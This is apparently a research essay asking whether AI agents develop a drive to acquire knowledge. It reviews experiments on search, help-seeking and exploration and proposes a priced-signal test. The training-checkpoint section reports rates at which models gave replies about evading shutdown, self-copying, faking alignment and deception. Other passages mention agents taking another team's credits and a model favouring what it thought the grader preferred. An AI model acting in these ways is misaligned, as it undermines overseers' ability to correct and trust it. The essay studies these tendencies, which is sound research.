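A penalty of 0.05 per search cut one model's searching by two thirds, and a bonus of 0.3 helped raise another's rate of asking about ambiguous questions from 8.7% to 87.3%. If modest changes in reward can change information-seeking this much, how often an agent searches or asks reflects training choices at least as much as any general tendency. We therefore can't tell from these rates whether an agent has a drive to acquire knowledge.

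Some habits are harder to change. When Qwen3-8B's reward included a penalty for testing a file, it ran fewer tests but still always ran one first. Attempts to train agents to notice planted solutions had no effect. The training methods may have been too weak, so these failures aren't good evidence of an underlying tendency either.

The controlled experiments on rewards mostly used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, a few hundred training steps and a narrow set of tasks. They can't rule out a more general tendency to seek information in larger models that train for longer on many kinds of work. If gathering information helps with most of those tasks, an agent might learn to do it even where nobody rewarded it. *VGR-Searcher* (2026), which trains an agent to search for images as well as text, is a small example of searching and success rising together. Over 77 training updates, average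 tool calls per task rose from 143 to 175, while average reward rose from 0.43 to 0.60.

Another reason for caution is that Claude Opus 4.5 reached 89.5% coverage, far more than the small models, without any training from Ye and colleagues. Their finding that task training narrows exploration may therefore not hold for stronger models. Anthropic's training may have rewarded exploration, or the ability may have come from more general training. To find out which, researchers would have to train two versions of a model that size with different rewards, then test both on tasks where neither had been rewarded for exploring.

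## Would any of this behaviour show a drive to acquire knowledge?

To find out whether an agent has a drive to acquire knowledge, a researcher has to change the conditions and see how the agent responds, because counting searches can't settle the question. A habit, instrumental information-seeking and a drive should lead to different behaviour when the conditions change.

| What the researcher changes | Habit | Instrumental information-seeking | Drive to acquire knowledge |
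|---|---|---|---|
| The information can't affect the task | Searches if the situation resembles training | Won't pay | Pays |
| The task is already settled | May continue | Stops | Continues |
| The agent gets an unrelated goal | Searches if the new task looks like the old ones | Seeks only what the new goal needs | Pays under most goals |
| Searching lowers the reward | Hardly responds | Searches only if the benefit is greater | Accepts some loss |
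| The prompt or harness changes | May disappear | Changes only if the value or price does | Persists |

None of these signs is enough alone, because an agent that searches out of habit may also give something up for useless information. But a drive to acquire knowledge should depend on whether there is anything to learn, so an agent with that drive would give something up for a new fact and refuse to do so for one it already had. An agent that checks out of habit would act the same way in both cases.

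### How close existing studies come

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a model will give something up for information that can't affect a task. Three Claude models could move freely between four rooms of letters and had no task to complete. The letters in one room dealt with subjects the model had said it liked, and those in another criticized it.

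In one condition, entering the favorite room cost 20 coins and entering the critical room cost 2. Claude Opus 4 still read more letters in its favorite room, averaging 6.0 compared with 4.0. In another condition, the agent earned 2 coins for the favorite room and 20 for the critical one. Opus 4 then read about equally in both (3.6 and 3.3), while Claude Sonnet 4 read less in its favorite room than in the critical one (2.5 and 4.6).

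Opus 4 therefore spent coins on reading that served no task. However, the coins had no other use, so it may have given up nothing. The letters were also messages to answer rather than facts to learn. A preference for certain topics could lead an agent to read everything about one subject and ignore all others.

There is even less evidence on the other signs. Research agents often kept searching after they had found the decisive document, but nobody had told them they were done. No study seems to have offered one agent the same information under several unrelated goals. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked questions far more often in one harness than in another, so at least some tendencies to seek information don't persist when the software changes.

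*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) offers a good model for further tests, although it studied shortcuts rather than knowledge. The study gave ten agents computer tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on a short budget. Each task had a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team. When the rules permitted the shortcut and it helped, agents took it in 17 of 210 runs. When the rules permitted it but it was useless, they took it in only 1. The agents evidently took the shortcut mostly as a means to an end. A researcher could test whether the same is true of information by making it useless for the task and seeing whether agents still seek it.

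### Help that can only lose points

The most direct test of whether models will give up reward is *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with an extra option to consult an expert. A right answer earned 1 point, whether it came from the model or the expert, and consulting deducted a stated number of points. At the largest deduction, 1.5 points, a model that consulted would score −0.5 even if the expert was right, while a model that answered wrongly by itself would score 0.

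All seven main models, which were open models with reasoning turned off, still consulted the expert at that price, on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. In a wider comparison of 46 models, 16 clearly did so more than half the time.

An agent that valued knowledge should ask a better expert more often, but these models hardly did, even though they appeared to give something up for knowledge. When help was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% changed the rate of asking by between −4.3 and +5.6 percentage points. Maximizing expected score would have raised it by 42 to 72 points. Adding a small penalty for waiting for help made four of the models ask more, by 12 to 14 points. Simply mentioning that the expert would reply after 0 seconds made five models ask more.

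The models also had trouble with the calculation. They could nearly always identify the larger of two numbers, but when they had to work out the better action from the accuracies and the price, they chose it only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. When they were given both expected scores, they chose it 83.4% to 99.7% of the time. The researchers read each decision from the first token of the reply, which left no room for working anything out. The wording and poor arithmetic therefore explain the models' losses better than a drive to acquire knowledge does.

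### An experiment with priced signals

A better experiment would offer agents signals whose value the researcher can calculate. Take the earlier example of a file that has format A with probability 0.7, where a correct guess earns 1 point. Before guessing, the agent could buy any of three signals:

- **A useful test:** it reports the file's format correctly 80% of the time, so it is worth 0.10.
- **An irrelevant fact:** it truthfully describes a file in someone else's job, so it is new to the agent but worth nothing to it.
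- **A repeated fact:** it restates something in the agent's instructions, so it is neither new nor useful.

The researcher would vary the prices and repeat the offer under unrelated goals, such as routing a delivery, repairing a machine or winning a game. Sometimes the offer would come after the agent had submitted its final answer.

| Reason for searching | Useful test at 0.05 | Useful test at 0.15 | Irrelevant fact at 0.01 | Repeated fact at 0.01 |
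|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of checking | Buys | Buys | Buys | Buys |
| Instrumental | Buys | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| Drive | Buys | May buy | Buys | Declines |

Real choices would be less tidy, so the researcher could fit a formula to them, separately for each goal:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{buy})}{1-P(\text{buy})} = \alpha + \beta V - \gamma c + \delta I$$

Here $V$ is the signal's value for the task, $c$ is its price, and $I$ is the information it gives the agent, in bits. A pure habit would produce a high $\alpha$ and small values for the other coefficients. Instrumental information-seeking would make $\beta$ and $\gamma$ large and roughly equal, with $\delta$ near zero. A drive would make $\delta$ positive under most goals, and $\delta/\gamma$ would be the price the agent would pay for each bit beyond the signal's value for the task.

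The researcher should tell some agents at the start that the session ends after this task and nothing carries over, and tell others that more tasks will follow in which the irrelevant facts might help. An agent that buys irrelevant facts only in the second case is planning ahead. One that buys them in both cases may be curious, or may generally expect information to be useful later, despite being told otherwise. The researcher could also ask the agent, in a copy of the conversation, whether the facts could affect its score, to catch purchases that come from misunderstanding.

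Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* that conflicting instructions and unintended hints can produce behaviour that looks interesting but is only an artifact of the test. A menu of things to buy is a hint to buy something. Offering the repeated fact helps test for this effect, because an agent that is just following the hint should buy that too. Running the experiment with several prompts and harnesses would show whether any preference for new facts holds across them.

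### Searching a lot, and searching too little

Without such an experiment, the amount of searching is weak evidence of a drive. Several small models kept querying a source after they had judged its results useless, even when each query had a stated price. The models that consulted an expert at a net loss were hardly influenced by how good the expert was. Search that responds to neither evidence nor price looks like a habit. If search does respond to them, the simplest explanation is that it serves the task. *From Search to Decision* (2026), a survey of how training shapes information-seeking, uses much the same standard for good retrieval, which should respond to expected benefit and cost, "not merely task difficulty". To show a drive, an agent would have to seek more information than this standard justifies, and do so because of what it could learn.

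Agents' failure to explore enough is also weak evidence against the prediction of a drive, because it can come from a lack of skill. Some agents ran out of ideas for what to test, lost track of where they had been, or overlooked a planted solution to their task. Bostrom's argument concerns agents that can work out what would help them, and these agents often couldn't.

Most tests also end with the task, so anything extra the agent learns has no later use. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) studied what happens when knowledge stays useful. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to choose among three slot machines, and rewarded it only for winning. The odds stayed the same for a random number of rounds and then changed. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and always choosing the best machine scores 1, the model scored 0.70 when the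 odds lasted 30 rounds on average, 0.33 when they lasted 3, and 0.04 when they changed every round. Cutting its memory from 1,024 tokens to 32 also reduced its score to about zero.

These scores show why an agent in a one-off test has little reason to learn more than it needs. They aren't direct evidence that the model stopped exploring, because no strategy can benefit from information that is out of date or forgotten.

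Rentschler and Roberts also trained a version of the model only for its immediate reward. It still varied its choices at first, then varied them less with experience. They suggest that the model's uncertainty about the rewards caused this variation. If so, it explored without choosing any action for what it might learn. This is another reason not to infer motives from exploration alone.

### What better exploration adds

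The strongest agents of late 2026 explore well, as GPT-6 Astra did in unfamiliar games and Claude Opus 5.5 did on research problems. Someone might take this as confirmation that capable agents come to pursue knowledge.

This behaviour confirms that these agents can find out what they need when a goal requires it. An agent with a drive to acquire knowledge would also use resources to learn things its goal didn't require. An efficient explorer may even acquire less information than a clumsy one.

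Still, the improvement matters for future tests. If a small model from 2024 ignores a useful fact, it may not have recognized that the fact was useful. That explanation is much less plausible for an agent that can work out the rules of a game from a few moves, so a negative result with such an agent would be stronger evidence against a drive to acquire knowledge.

### Could the studies have found a drive?

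No study has clearly found a drive to acquire knowledge. How much this tells us depends on how likely the studies were to find one. If a study would detect a real drive with probability $d$ and wrongly report one with probability $f$, a negative result multiplies the odds that the drive exists by

$$\frac{1-d}{1-f}.$$

Suppose the probability of a drive starts at 50% and $f$ is 0.05. A negative result lowers it to about 17% if the study would detect 80% of real drives, but only to about 49% if the study would detect 10%.

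Most existing experiments are probably closer to the second case. They offer only information related to the task, score the result, then stop. Tagliabue and Dung make a similar point about their own tests of AI welfare, where a negative result may mean that what they were testing for is absent or that the test can't measure it.

The potion-brewing game was more likely to reveal such a drive, because players could learn extra recipes if they accepted some failed turns. Most of the models learned few extra recipes, which is some evidence against a strong drive in those models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result was ambiguous. Nobody has reported a comparable test of the best agents of late 2026 with full reasoning.

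### Following one model through training

If a drive emerges during training, researchers might detect it by testing the same model at many stages. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) did this in October for instrumental tendencies more generally. They tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released checkpoints (copies saved during training). The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from preferences between answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

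The researchers tested 16 checkpoints with InstrumentalEval, which Yufei He and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has 76 written scenarios in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behavior, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. GPT-4o rated each reply from 0 to 1 for signs of the behavior, and replies rated 0.5 or higher counted as instrumental.

| Checkpoint | Instrumental replies | 95% interval |
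|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% | 15.8% to 35.5% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 27.6% to 48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2% to 57.9% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2% to 31.6% |
| Step 1,375 | 17.1% | 9.2% to 25.0% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3% to 19.7% |

The rate rose early in reinforcement learning and then fell below its starting point. In a larger version with 32 billion parameters, it went from 35.5% at the start to 22.4% at the end, but the researchers tested only those two checkpoints.

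The early peak is the least certain part. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the final model's replies but only 55% at step 200, where random guessing would have produced about 50% agreement. The 1,024-token limit on replies may also have contributed to the later fall, because if later checkpoints reasoned at greater length, more of their replies could have ended before they reached a plan.

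Alparslan and colleagues also checked whether harmful-sounding scenarios explained the pattern, by removing the part of the scores that distinguished those scenarios from the rest. The average at every checkpoint stayed the same to three decimal places. This suggests that the method can't change the averages, in which case the check couldn't have found a problem.

The researchers warn that an instrumental reply doesn't establish that the model has a matching internal goal, or that it would behave the same way elsewhere. Some scenarios also invite such replies, such as a question about how the model would handle climate skeptics at a conference, including any steps "that humans may not immediately notice". Most importantly here, none of the six categories covers acquiring knowledge. The study's method is useful, though, because researchers could repeat it with priced signals.

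Replies on this test also depend heavily on the prompt. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added a few lines to each scenario that either encouraged the model to protect its ability to finish the job or forbade behaviour such as deception and resisting shutdown. Qwen3-30B Instruct gave instrumental replies 81.7% of the time with the encouragement and 2.8% with the prohibition. The experiment didn't test the scenarios without added lines, so it doesn't show how the model replies by default. The low rate under the prohibition doesn't rule out a drive either, because an agent could have one and still obey a direct order not to act on it.

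Reinforcement learning can strengthen a broad tendency. OpenAI tested checkpoints from one of its training runs, before safety training, and found that the model increasingly favored what it believed the grader preferred over what other authorities preferred.

### Does the tendency come with capability or with training?

Even if current agents have no drive to acquire knowledge, people who expect one to appear with capability can argue that the conditions for it have been missing. Agents have lacked the skill to see what is worth learning, the memory to keep it, and tasks that recur often enough to make learning it useful. Developers are now providing all three. In the slot-machine experiment, exploration emerged from reward alone once knowledge stayed useful and the model could remember it.

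On this view, an agent can have the drive without being curious. An agent that works for the same company for years would have good reason to learn about the company's customers, systems and staff long before a task required it. If this is true for nearly any job, many agents will develop such a drive.

Some experiments have changed the tendency directly, which supports the view that it depends on training. Changing the reward sharply reduced some agents' searching or ended it. After You and colleagues fine-tuned three of their models, the models lost 59% to 87% fewer points on new questions through poor decisions about consulting. Searches also take time and money, so developers have a commercial reason to discourage unnecessary ones. A more capable agent may also be better at recognizing worthless information, and so seek less of it.

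Developers can also build curiosity into an agent. Amayuelas and colleagues describe WorldLLM, which explores without outside reward because its designers made it choose actions according to how well it predicts their results. Such a system shows that agents can pursue knowledge for its own sake, but not that they will do so unless designed to.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether training on many kinds of task produces a general tendency to gather information, even when doing so earns no reward. The priced-signal experiment could test this on checkpoints from several models, each trained with a different penalty for searching. If agents paid more for irrelevant facts as they became more capable, whatever the penalty, that would favor the view that training produces this tendency. If the amount they paid depended on the penalty instead of their capability, that would favor the opposing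 view.
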